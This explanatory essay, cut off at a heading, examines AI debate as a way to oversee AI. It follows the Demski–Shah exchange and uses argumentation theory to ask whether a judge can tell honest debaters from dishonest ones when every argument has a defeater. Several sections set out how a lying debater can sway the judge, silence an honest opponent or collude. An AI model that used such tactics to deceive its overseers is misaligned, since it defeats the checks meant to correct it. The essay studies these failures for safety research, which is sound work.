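# Can AI debate tell good arguments from bad ones if every argument can be defeated?

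## AI debate and the idea of a defeater

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge decides which debater argued better, and the debaters learn from that decision as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

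Debate was proposed to address a problem in supervising AI. A person can teach a robot to pick up a block by showing it how. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but a person can watch the attempts and pick the better one. For harder tasks, the person can neither do the work nor grade it, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also contain a mistake the person cannot spot, which someone then has to point out. Debate lets the AIs continue this exchange until the person can decide.

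### How the game works

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, since nobody assigns them sides. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. The debaters train by self-play. One neural network can argue both sides of many questions, and after each debate the training algorithm adjusts the network to argue more like the winner. The strongest Go programs of the time also learned by self-play. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

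In the 2018 paper's running example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge could have wrongly thought the matter closed after any of these statements, so the debate stops only when a debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind again.

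A simplified holiday game illustrates two game theory terms that come up often in this literature, "zero-sum" and "equilibrium". Suppose two debaters each name a destination at the same moment, and the judge ranks Bali above Alaska and Alaska above Hawaii. Whoever names the higher-ranked place scores +1 and the other scores −1. If they name the same place, both score 0. The game is zero-sum because one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both debaters name Alaska, either could switch to Bali and go from 0 to +1, so that pair of choices is not an equilibrium. If both name Bali, a debater who switches drops from 0 to −1, so neither gains by switching. This is the game's only equilibrium.

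That equilibrium depends only on the judge's ranking, whatever the facts about Bali are. If the judge ranks Bali first only because nobody mentioned passports, the equilibrium is still Bali. A real debate has later turns so that the debaters can correct this kind of mistake.

Whether they do repair it depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this hope with results from complexity theory about an idealised judge. They kept the game zero-sum because debaters who could both gain from the same debate might collude by not challenging each other's lies. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the work, suggested that good play might reward the debaters for sifting arguments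 even if nobody has a prior way of telling good ones from bad.

Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical question, and they ran one small test of it. The judge was an image classifier that identified a handwritten digit from six of its bright pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The program arguing for the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. When the second program didn't have to name its false digit in advance, that figure fell to 74.4%.

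That result is encouraging, though neither program could lie about a pixel, so the liar could deceive only by choosing which pixels to reveal. The failures are more interesting here. The liar's wins clustered on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have refuted a false 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules let players reveal only bright pixels.

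### From bad worlds to bad arguments

The debate literature asks whether a flaw can exist that nobody could state under any rules. This question grew out of *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019), which asked whether a world could be terrible by human standards, perhaps because it contains vast numbers of tortured simulated minds, yet terrible in a way that nobody could describe to us.

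At first he grants that it could. Only finitely many things can be described to a human being, and a powerful AI that set out to build such a world could make the hellish parts too complex to convey. He then asks whether a trustworthy AI, one that always speaks in ways that increase our understanding, could at least summarise what is wrong.

Armstrong thinks an AI could explain to us, at least roughly, why a world is hellish. Human values are unsettled and changeable, so anyone who calls a world hellish needs some procedure for establishing what those values are. The AI could report which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value. Armstrong considers a violation that no one could summarise for us even roughly "almost definitionally impossible", because our values come from us.

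The argument is decent but limited. It guarantees a summary, which may be much less than an explanation, and it relies on a trustworthy AI to provide that summary. Armstrong says he is very sceptical of getting such an AI. One reader also questioned the principle in the comments under *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, saying he knows that some pieces of art are bad but cannot explain why in formal language.

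Abram Demski, another writer on AI alignment, uses the idea in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). He wants a defence of debate that does not rely on "factored cognition", the assumption that hard questions break down into pieces small enough for a person to check. Relying on human approval is dangerous, he argues, because an AI that searches a huge range of options for the one a human evaluator likes best may well find one that looks wonderful but is terrible. A defeater, in Demski's usage, is an explanation that would turn the evaluator against such an option. If every terrible option has a defeater, an evaluator with a reliable supply of them would be safe from the worst options.

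An AI trained to argue against options will learn to argue persuasively against almost anything, including the good options. Demski's remedy is to assume that if an argument is bad, somebody can explain why, just as somebody can explain why a bad option is bad. This assumption also covers bad objections, bad objections to objections, and so on without end.

Demski illustrates it with a person who has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI says to buy a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat where pets aren't allowed, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten if that happened, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second AI concedes. Its objection about moving sounded decisive until the first AI answered it. Demski pairs the procedure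 with a scoring rule meant to make conceding score higher than bluffing.

Demski's judge differs from the judge in the 2018 theory, who has limited time but gets things right when given enough information. Demski imagines somebody who checks travel routes and approves any route that the AI describes as "peaceful" without looking at the distances. This judge makes silly mistakes but corrects them when someone explains them well enough. In this account, debate is mostly a way to give the judge those explanations.

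The reasoning about worlds is weaker when applied to arguments, however. Demski supports applying it by asking what it would even mean for an argument to be indescribably bad, which echoes Armstrong. But Armstrong could say that values come from people, so people should be able to understand a violation of them. The soundness of a proof or a chemical prediction doesn't depend on people, and a long proof may fail at a step that no human will ever follow. Demski's position is stronger for the arguments he mainly worries about, the manipulative ones that look valid on a first reading. Their fault lies partly in how they affect their audience, so it seems more likely that the audience could come to understand it.

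### True and false defeaters

From here on, a defeater is a statement that leads the judge to reject the argument it answers. Philosophers usually define the word more strictly. For Alvin Plantinga, in *Defeaters for Christian or Theistic Belief*, a new belief defeats an old one if the rational response is to give up the old belief or hold it less firmly. The definition used here depends only on the statement's effect on the judge, whose response need not be rational.

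A defeater is true if it points to a real flaw in an argument, and false if it convinces the judge even though the argument is sound. Demski calls false defeaters "pseudo-defeaters".

In the passport example, if the trip is two months away, Alice's objection to Bali is a false defeater, because it sways the judge even though Bali is fine. If the trip is ten days away, the same objection is a true defeater, and Bob's reassurance about the two-week service becomes the false one, at least for a judge who doesn't count the days. The wording is the same in both cases, and an inattentive judge reacts to it the same way.

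A sound argument, by definition, has no true defeater. Demski says this in the discussion under his post and adds that he should have stated it as an assumption. A sound argument may still have a false defeater.

A judge may also fail to recognise a flaw that somebody can describe. One commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argued that for a person to see that an argument is bad, the flaw must have a description simple enough for the person to understand, and the person must also see that the description fits the argument. The commenter thought that something like Armstrong's hypothesis might meet the first condition, but saw no reason to expect the second to hold in general.

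In an example that Irving and colleagues use for a different purpose, a debater says that a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. A judge who has never studied the mathematics can follow this short description of the flaw but can't tell whether it is true. The debaters then have to narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check, and Irving and colleagues admit that readers may feel uneasy about whether real people could manage this. "Describable" will therefore mean here that someone can put the flaw into words the judge can follow, and that the judge can see that the words apply.

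Another commenter doubted that the odds favour the truth. In the commenter's thought experiment, a student with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics has a week to prepare for a mathematical test. One superintelligent tutor tries to raise the student's score and another tries to lower it, but the student doesn't know which is which. The commenter expects the student to do badly, because half-truths easily damage a fragile understanding. The thought experiment doesn't settle the question, but it goes directly against the 2018 paper's central claim, and it is plausible even to someone who doesn't think judges are stupid.

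### Four cases

An argument may be good or bad, and either kind may or may not have a convincing defeater. If the debaters find whatever defeaters exist, that gives four cases.

| | Good arguments have no defeaters | Good arguments have defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Bad arguments have defeaters | Arguments that survive are good and arguments that fall are bad. The judge can learn which is which. | Every argument falls to some objection. The judge learns nothing from seeing one fall. |
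| Bad arguments have no defeaters | Nothing falls. The judge has only first impressions to go on. | Good arguments fall and bad ones stand. A judge who trusts the survivors gets it backwards. |

Demski assumes that every bad argument has a describable flaw, and therefore a defeater. This leaves open whether good arguments have defeaters too. The dispute is about the universal-defeater case, in which every argument, good or bad, has a defeater that would convince the judge. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that nothing inside a debate would then separate honesty from dishonesty.

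If every argument can be defeated, objections can be defeated as easily as the claims they attack, because objections are arguments too. False defeaters then work against true arguments just as true defeaters work against bad ones, and the judge's opinion keeps changing for as long as the debaters keep talking. Irving and colleagues described this symptom in 2018, writing that if each new statement still changes the judge's opinion at the end of a debate, "the model is not working". They proposed asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether it settles. This check is useful, but the opinion can also settle on a false claim.

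Real arguments will rarely fall neatly into one cell, so the value of a debate depends on how the judge's rejection rates for good and bad arguments compare. Suppose that by the end of a debate the judge has rejected a share *b* of the bad arguments and a share *g* of the good ones. If good and bad arguments are equally common at the start, the odds that a surviving argument is good are (1 − *g*) to (1 − *b*). With *b* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.6, the odds are 4 to 1, so survival is useful evidence even though the judge has rejected most of the good arguments. If *g* is also 0.9, the odds are even and survival carries no information. If *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.95, few arguments survive, but all of them are good.

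This last case also shows that debate needs at least some good arguments to have no convincing defeater, because a good argument helps the judge only where it stands up to attack. Demski's shorthand, "defeaters have defeaters", can give the impression that good arguments must have defeaters too, but it refers to bad defeaters, which somebody must be able to expose.

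## The objection that honesty and dishonesty would look the same

Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* on 29 December 2020. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, replied in the comments, and for much of the thread they argued about how to score a debate. Along the way, Shah raised a broader objection and came to think that no scoring rule could solve the problem. His reasons are easiest to see in the rule that Demski proposed.

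### Scoring each statement

Demski's judge scores every statement, whereas the judge of Irving and colleagues names one winner at the end. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns until neither has anything to add or a random draw stops the debate. After each turn, the judge considers whether the newest statement would decisively defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. If it seems to, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0 for that turn. The points add up over the whole debate.

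In Demski's $100 example, the second AI objects that the person might have to move house, so it gains 1 point and the first AI loses 2. The first AI replies with the point about Sally taking the kitten, so it gains 1 point and the second AI loses 2. The second AI then concedes, and both finish on −1. If the second AI had conceded at once, both would have finished on 0, so it lost a point by raising an objection that didn't hold up. The first AI also lost a point, although it had done nothing wrong.

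Demski wanted a running total so that telling one lie wouldn't give a debater a reason to tell another. Points already lost stay lost, and the score for the next statement depends only on the judge's reaction to it and the reply it gets. He hoped this would also make training simpler, because the training algorithm could look ahead one reply instead of to a final verdict.

He chose the penalty of 2 to deal with lies told in the hope that the debate will stop. Let *p* be the chance that the debate stops after any given turn. Suppose a debater tells a lie that convinces the judge for the moment, and the opponent is certain to refute it if the debate goes on. The lie earns 1 point immediately. With probability 1 − *p* the opponent gets to speak, and the liar pays the penalty. If the penalty is *L*, the lie earns on average

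1 − *L*(1 − *p*).

With a penalty of 1, this comes to 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, which is positive if there is any chance of stopping. At *p* = 0.1, a debater gains an average of 0.1 points from a lie that the opponent will expose nine times in ten. With a penalty of 2, the average score for lying is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is −0.8 at *p* = 0.1. Conceding scores 0, so the debater now does better by conceding.

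Against a perfect opponent, a penalty above about 1.11 would be enough to deter lying at *p* = 0.1. The larger penalty of 2 can also deter lying when opponents sometimes miss a lie. If the opponent finds the refutation with probability *r*, the lie's expected reward is 1 − 2(1 − *p*)*r*, which at *p* = 0.1 is negative once *r* is above roughly 0.56. The rule does need debates to go on for a while, because if *p* is above one half, even a penalty of 2 is too small.

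### Why a losing debater keeps talking

Demski designed all this to make conceding attractive, because he thought a zero-sum game with a final verdict discourages it. Suppose the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and one debater has run out of honest arguments. Conceding guarantees −1, but if the debater can find one more false defeater, the judge's opinion flips. The opponent then flips it back, they continue this way, and whoever speaks last wins.

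Demski put the chance of getting the last word at 50%. If the debate stops with probability *p* after each turn, the debater about to speak gets the last word with probability 1/(2 − *p*), or about 53% at *p* = 0.1. Carrying on then scores about +0.05 on average, while giving up scores −1, so a debater who cares only about the score will carry on.

Scoring each statement separately doesn't fix this as long as the game stays zero-sum. If a convincing objection moves 1 point from the opponent to the speaker, a false objection earns a point and at worst loses it again. This matches the penalty of 1 in the calculation above, so lying always has a small positive value.

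Shah thought Demski was too pessimistic about the zero-sum game, because if both debaters name their answers at the same time, both can give the same true answer and have nothing left to argue about. Demski accepted that this is an equilibrium but called it an extremely weak one. A debater that gave a false answer and then argued to the end would win about half the time, so lying would also score 0 on average. He added that a debater that is honest except when it should concede would do as well as a fully honest one, and better against opponents that sometimes miss a refutation. Training could therefore drift towards that strategy.

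Shah replied that the two sides tie only if false defeaters exist for the honest answer. If there are none, the liar runs out of replies and loses. The disagreement about points was turning into a disagreement about which defeaters exist.

### The case for keeping the game zero-sum

Vojtech Kovarik argued in July 2020 that debate has to be zero-sum. He sees debate's purpose much as Demski does, and *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes his argument in full.

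Kovarik imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other side's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. He says the debater will speak up if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but will keep quiet if it makes both debaters lose.

He doesn't give the starting odds, but the example works if they are even. Suppose that speaking up raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55% whenever the judge isn't confused, and that the judge is confused in a tenth of debates. The debater then wins 49.5% of the time and loses outright 40.5% of the time. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, speaking up averages +0.09 if confusion leads to a draw and −0.01 if it makes both debaters lose. Silence averages 0, so the rule that both lose gives the debater a small incentive to hide a fatal flaw.

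Kovarik argued more generally that any game that isn't zero-sum gives the debaters a shared total to protect, and that protecting it may conflict with exposing each other's mistakes. Demski agreed about the penalty for confusion, which his own rule doesn't have. He also admitted that the general worry applies to his game once the debaters leave the honest equilibrium. If false defeaters are always available, a debater can always gain 1 point by making the opponent lose 2. Demski compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other but both would do better if neither did. Unlike the players in that game, his debaters take turns and can quit, and he thought quitting early was quite reasonable for a debater who doesn't trust its opponent.

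Another commenter raised the common concern that debaters might collude. Demski thought this made training sound too much like a negotiation between people. He argued that if the algorithm rewards each player for its immediate score, players of a prisoner's dilemma learn to harm each other, whatever they might have agreed to. He conceded that a debater could develop its own goals during training and collude to pursue them, but thought that problem would need a more general solution.

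Demski also had a positive reason for giving up zero-sum scoring. If researchers could look inside a neural network and see when it was working out how to deceive the judge, they could penalise this in both debaters in his game, because he wants both to be honest. In the ordinary turn-by-turn game, the second debater is supposed to find a plausible lie when the first answer is true, so the same penalty might stop training from making progress. Demski admitted that this advantage is fragile, because a rule requiring the second debater to answer before conceding could force it to lie in his game too. Shah's remark about simultaneous answers weakens the advantage further, because a zero-sum game doesn't need a liar either if both debaters can give the same true answer.

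### A lie that nobody challenges

The problem Kovarik predicted does occur in Demski's game. In Shah's counterexample, the first debater lies, and the second concedes because an honest objection would only get a false reply.

For example, suppose the trip in the holiday debate is ten days away and Bob recommends Bali anyway. Alice could truthfully object about the passport, but she expects Bob's reassurance about the two-week service to win the judge back. Her objection would earn her 1 point and then lose her 2 with probability 0.9, for an average of −0.8. Conceding scores 0, so she concedes. Bob also scores 0, and the judge books Bali.

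Demski meant the sum to deter liars, but it now deters the honest debater. Alice could then point out that two weeks is longer than ten days. In the universal-defeater case, Bob has a convincing answer to that too, and each full exchange leaves Alice a point worse off. If neither ever gives up, she loses about 4.2 points on average by objecting.

This is an equilibrium in which Bob answers every objection and Alice concedes every time. Alice can't gain by objecting, because Bob always answers, and Bob risks nothing by answering, because Alice always concedes. The equilibrium requires only that every statement has a defeater and that *p* is below one half, so it exists whether or not what Bob says is true.

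Shah considered this worse than the zero-sum game, and Demski agreed that it was "really bad". Demski tried to repair it by suggesting that Bob might not dare to answer Alice, because she could expose him again. That would work if the debaters were already fairly honest. Shah asked why anyone should assume they were, and Demski said he had no reason to offer.

### Why changing the points doesn't help

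After the counterexample Shah made a broader claim, that in the worst case no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The debaters have only two things to go on, the statements they can make and the judge's reactions to them.
2. On Demski's assumptions, every dishonest argument has a defeater. What sets honest arguments apart is that at least some of them have none.
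3. In the worst case every statement has a defeater, including every honest one, so that difference is gone.
4. For any honest strategy there will then be an equivalent strategy that is dishonest at least some of the time.
5. A scoring rule that uses only the judge's reactions therefore can't make honesty the only equilibrium.

Honesty can still be one equilibrium among several, as Demski's post had said. If everyone else is honest, a debater prefers a true defeater to a false one, because an honest opponent will concede to a true defeater but refute a false one. Demski also noted that false defeaters for every argument could create other equilibria, and he called finding the honest equilibrium a challenge for whoever designs the training. Shah added that a better choice of points couldn't remove the bad equilibria in this worst case.

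Training may settle into any of the game's equilibria, and it can be hard to tell which one it has reached. In the honest equilibrium of Demski's game, the first debater tells the truth and the second concedes. In Shah's counterexample, the first debater lies and the second concedes. Both debates consist of one statement and a concession, and both debaters score 0. An early concession therefore doesn't show which equilibrium training has reached. Demski pointed out that it isn't necessarily a sign of the wrong one, since honest debaters concede as soon as they can. Short debates also give the debaters little practice at answering false objections, which is the skill Demski's proposal relies on.

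Shah suspected that in this worst case, any rule that relies on the judge would lead to one of two outcomes. Either the first debater says something and the second concedes, or the debaters keep defeating each other's last statement, and whoever speaks last wins if the debate ever stops.

### What the argument takes for granted

Shah's counterexample stands up well. His general claim needs more than the premise that every argument has a defeater.

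One problem with the objection is that it assumes a counterargument either works or doesn't. This assumption comes from Demski, who preferred it but granted that some counterarguments work more often than others when the judge is fallible. If true counterarguments convince the judge 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, the judge's reactions are still evidence of which are true.

A scoring rule may not use that information, however. Suppose Alice is playing under Demski's rule against a liar who answers everything, and the liar's false replies convince the judge 60% of the time. Ignoring the small chance of stopping, objecting and then giving up earns her 0.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.6) = −0.18 on average, so she still concedes. If false replies convinced the judge only 40% of the time, she would earn 0.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = +0.18 and would object. The threshold is 50%, which matches Demski's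 comment that the chance of the opponent finding and using a false defeater has to stay below 50% in all cases. He called this "a pretty high bar", and a judge who is fairly good at telling true objections from false ones may still not meet it.

The objection also depends on which claims defeat which. Suppose a debate has one true claim and two false ones. The true claim defeats both false claims, the first false claim defeats the true one, and the second false claim defeats the first. Every claim has a defeater, but only the true claim defeats both of the others. A rule that had the judge hear every pair could identify the true claim from the judge's reactions alone.

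Shah's premise that every argument has a defeater doesn't by itself make honesty and dishonesty look the same. The pattern of defeats must also stay the same when the honest and dishonest arguments trade places, as it does when a true claim and a false claim defeat each other. Shah was explicitly describing a worst case, and nothing guarantees that real arguments avoid it. His counterexample to Demski's rule doesn't need this symmetry, because Bob can answer everything, and Alice can concede, whenever no statement is safe from defeat.

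Shah also assumes that honest and dishonest debaters have equally good moves available, which is not true in some formal models. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) sets out a model in which the true state of the world restricts which arguments the debaters can make. A debater on the wrong side may therefore lack a reply that the other side would have had. The model fits debates about documents or measurements, which a judge can inspect, better than debates in free text, where a debater can type anything.

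Another assumption is that debaters can find defeaters without effort. Debaters in a true equilibrium would know every move open to them, including, as Demski acknowledged, all the plausible lies. But debaters in training have to search for defeaters. If false defeaters are harder to find than true ones, honest and dishonest arguments may fare differently in practice even though both have defeaters.

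Finally, the objection assumes that the reward comes only from the judge. Shah himself said that it doesn't apply if the training process has some other source of information about which arguments are good.

### Two meanings of "honest"

Demski and Shah misunderstood each other in part of the exchange because they meant different things by "honest". Demski explained that by a dishonest argument he meant a manipulative one, which looks valid to a person on first reading but is bad in some sense that he didn't fully specify. Shah realised late in the discussion that he had been using a different definition, under which an answer is honest if arguments that eventually have no defeaters can justify it.

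Shah defines an honest answer as one that rests on arguments nobody can defeat in the end, which assumes the point in dispute. Every honest answer then has at least one argument that survives, so the hoped-for result, that honesty wins, almost follows from the definition. In the universal-defeater case, no answer would count as honest, and it would make no sense to ask whether debate can separate honest answers from dishonest ones.

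Under Demski's meaning, an argument can be free of manipulation and still lose to a false defeater, just as Alice's true warning about the passport loses to Bob's reassurance. Shah's worst case makes sense only on this reading, since it describes honest arguments that have dishonest defeaters.

The difference explains some of their earlier disagreement. Shah had argued that Demski's assumption would let a person verify any correct answer step by step, through a tree of smaller questions. Demski replied by asking what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish, and nothing anyone now knows could establish this. "Fish" is then the correct answer, but no argument supports it. Shah agreed that debate would never produce that answer. He said the honest answer is that nobody can tell, or perhaps a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate.

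Honesty therefore has to depend on what the debaters could reasonably believe, not simply on what is true. Even that doesn't guarantee a convincing argument, since a debater may have good grounds for a belief and still be unable to convey them to this particular judge. Demski's assumption doesn't cover that case, because it concerns only bad arguments.

Shah accepted that his definition "doesn't correspond to reality", though he found it an interesting theoretical exercise. Demski said that he had more or less been taking it as a definition of honesty too, and that he objected to using it to define a correct answer. So both had sometimes reasoned as though honest arguments eventually stand, but neither had stated this assumption at the start.

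### What each of them gave up

Demski conceded the most. He edited *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* to say that the discussion had made him see his analysis as "pretty weird". He had wanted to abandon zero-sum scoring to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. He now wrote that if a dishonest debater can always find something convincing to say, there are bigger problems, because a human judge cannot distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

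This left few cases where Demski's scoring rule would help. If false defeaters are always available, the rule can silence honest debaters, as Alice's case shows. If they are hard to find during training, a dishonest debater will probably run out of them anyway, so the rule isn't needed to end the argument. Demski concluded that the rule would be useful only in a strange situation, and that he hadn't given much of an argument for preferring it. Kovarik's warning about non-zero-sum games thus held up better than Demski's reply to it. This doesn't show that zero-sum scoring solves the problem, since Shah's worst case covers zero-sum rules too.

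Shah withdrew his claim about step-by-step verification, agreeing that it didn't follow from Demski's assumptions. He also agreed that a difference in how hard defeaters are to find could support the claim that debate leads to honest behaviour in practice. He still held that at least some good arguments must have no convincing defeater, unless the AI systems get information about good and bad arguments from outside the debate.

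Demski thought it natural to suppose that, for any claim, a debater could produce some text that would turn a person against it, however good the argument for it. He called this the conservative assumption, because he had no strong reason to think that people aren't "that hackable".

This supposition seems a sensible starting point for a safety argument, though it is a very strong one when the judge can take a week, consult other people and reread the argument. A string that briefly sways a tired reader may not permanently sway a careful one. But Demski's caution is about very capable debaters, and nobody has searched the space of possible arguments well enough to say what such debaters would find.

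Demski fell back on an argument about training instead of equilibrium. Training changes a network in small steps. A debater that has always been honest may be bad at lying, and a small change toward lying will produce clumsy lies that honest opponents easily refute. He suggested that the debater would have to invent "the whole art of lying" in a single step to get past this. Honest debaters might therefore stay honest even though better strategies exist.

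Demski offered this as the best version of a position he had held only implicitly, and spelling it out lowered his confidence in debate. He had been thinking of misleading counterarguments as merely hard to find, but now saw that an honest equilibrium requires that none exist. He thought this applied to ordinary debate as well as to his own version. The argument about training requires only that misleading counterarguments be hard to find, but he expected it to be difficult to gain confidence in. It also needs an account of how the debaters became honest in the first place, which his picture of small steps away from honesty doesn't provide.

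The exchange leaves three ways to avoid Shah's objection. The first is to assume that some good arguments have no convincing defeater, so that an honest debater can eventually say something the opponent cannot answer. Shah thought debate needed this assumption to work without outside information. Demski preferred a second assumption, that false defeaters may exist for everything but are harder to find than true ones. This difference would help during training but stop helping once the debaters could find them all. The third way, which Shah mentioned in brackets, is to give the AI systems outside information about which arguments are good.

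## What logic and epistemology say when every argument is attacked

Logicians were studying something very like Shah's worst case, in which every argument has a convincing defeater, long before anyone proposed AI debate. They treat it as a problem about defeasible reasoning, in which learning more may force a person to withdraw a conclusion. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the subject to Aristotle and credits AI with much of the interest in it over the last forty years.

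### Arguments as points, attacks as arrows

Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist then at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, developed the standard theory. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), he set out to give a scientific account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best."

Dung begins with an argument between two speakers, I and A, whose countries are at war. Speaker I says that A's government is blocking negotiations by not recognising I's government. A replies that I's government doesn't recognise A's either. Speaker I then says that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If A can't answer that, Speaker I wins.

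In Dung's theory, the content of these arguments doesn't matter. Each argument is a point in a graph, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first attacks the second. In the quarrel, I's opening and A's reply attack each other, I's last remark attacks A's reply, and nothing attacks I's last remark. For AI debate, an arrow from *x* to *y* can mean that a judge rejects *y* after hearing *x* and nothing against *x*. In the universal-defeater case, every point has at least one arrow pointing at it.

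Four definitions do most of the work:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks a member.
- A set **defends** an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- To build the **grounded extension**, start with the arguments that have no attackers, add whatever they defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
- A **preferred extension** is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and isn't part of any larger set that does the same.

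In the quarrel, nothing attacks I's last remark, so it enters the grounded extension first. It defends I's opening by attacking A's reply, so the opening enters next. These two arguments also form the only preferred extension.

The grounded extension suits a cautious reasoner, who accepts only what follows from arguments that nobody can attack. A preferred extension is closer to a consistent point of view that somebody could defend against every attack, and a map may have several. Neither standard is defined in terms of truth. Prakken (2025) explains in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, that theories of this kind concern whether a reasoner is justified in accepting a claim.

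If every argument has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty. The proof takes two lines:

1. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend only arguments that have no attackers, and there are none.
2. The procedure therefore adds nothing at its first step, and every later step starts from the same empty set and adds nothing again.

A cautious judge therefore accepts nothing and rejects nothing when every argument has a defeater. Prakken counts an argument as overruled only if an accepted argument attacks it, and calls everything between acceptance and overruling "defensible". With no accepted arguments, every argument on the map is defensible, whether good or bad, so Shah's objection provably holds for the cautious standard.

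### Three patterns of attack

In a finite chain of attacks, the last argument determines which of the others stand. Suppose someone argues that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. A second argument is that Tweety is a penguin and doesn't fly, and a third is that the penguin sighting was unreliable. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it stands. It defeats the second, so the first stands too. In a longer chain, the last argument stands and so does every second one before it, so adding one more attack at the end reverses the outcome for every earlier argument.

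The transcript of a finished debate looks like such a chain if each statement attacks the one before. Nobody answered its last statement, so a judge who applies the cautious standard to the transcript alone always reaches a verdict. This happens even in the universal-defeater case, where the same standard applied to every possible argument gives no verdict. In Dung's theory, an argument is unattacked only if no attack on it exists, but the last statement in a debate may be unattacked only because time ran out. This is the source of the last-word advantage that game theorists have since measured in a model.

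If the chain never ends, with argument 2 attacking argument 1, argument 3 attacking argument 2, and so on, the grounded extension is empty, but there are two preferred extensions, the odd-numbered arguments and the even-numbered ones. Argument 3 defends argument 1 by attacking argument 2, its only attacker. Argument 5 defends argument 3 in the same way, and so on. The even-numbered arguments defend each other similarly. No mixture of odd and even works, because a set that contains an argument must also contain its defender two places further on, so a mixed set would eventually contain two neighbours, one attacking the other.

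If two debaters take turns, the opening debater makes all the odd-numbered arguments and the opponent makes all the even-numbered ones. Each debater's case is consistent and includes an answer to every attack on it. Nothing on the map favours either debater, so here Shah's objection holds under the generous standard too.

If statements have a maximum length, debaters have only finitely many to choose from. If each of those has an attacker, tracing the attacks backwards must eventually lead back to a statement already visited, so some of the attacks form a circle. Dung uses a well-known example of the smallest circle between different arguments: Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and he wasn't one because he was a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, and each forms a preferred extension by itself.

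A circle of two can leave other claims better off. Take four arguments about the holiday in Bali:

- *a*: The judge already has a valid passport, in a drawer at home.
- *b*: The judge already has a valid passport, in the office safe.
- *c*: The judge can't go to Bali, because a new passport wouldn't arrive in time.
- *d*: The judge should go to Bali.

Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, since one passport can't be in two places. Both attack *c*, because a judge with a passport doesn't need a new one. Argument *c* attacks *d*. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}. Neither contains *c*, because only *b* could defend *c* against *a*, and *b* also attacks *c*. But both contain *d*, so a judge who can't work out where the passport is can still conclude that the trip is possible.

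So when every argument is attacked, the cautious standard accepts none of them, but other standards can still accept some. A claim can still do better than its rivals because of the pattern of attacks, even if it and all its defenders are attacked.

This result can mislead the judge. Suppose the judge has no passport and both *a* and *b* are lies. The map is the same, so *d* still belongs to both preferred extensions, and *c*, the true objection and the one warning the judge needed, belongs to neither. An experienced judge would probably notice that *a* and *b* contradict each other and suspect that somebody is inventing passports. That suspicion could go on the map as a new argument, but in the universal-defeater case another argument would attack it too.

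Prakken prefers to say that arguments can be justified in different senses, and he doesn't claim that *d* is as secure as the claim that Tweety flies. The claim about Tweety relies on a doubt that is itself justified, whereas *d* relies on arguments that are merely defensible.

The generous standard can also accept nothing. If three arguments attack each other in a circle, any set that defends one of them must include an argument in conflict with it, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. A single argument that attacks itself can rule out every other argument in a debate. Suppose a debater says that no statement in the debate deserves the judge's trust, which attacks every statement, including itself. No conflict-free set can contain this remark, and if nothing else attacks it, no set can defend anything against it, so the judge has no arguments left to accept. This seems absurd,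 and Prakken thinks a proper treatment has to consider what the arguments contain as well as which ones attack which.

In a more ordinary version from Knoks's *Defeasibility in Epistemology* (2020), an authority on epistemology tells someone that the rule "believe outstanding testimony" is false, so following the rule means believing the authority and giving up the rule.

### Who may repeat an argument

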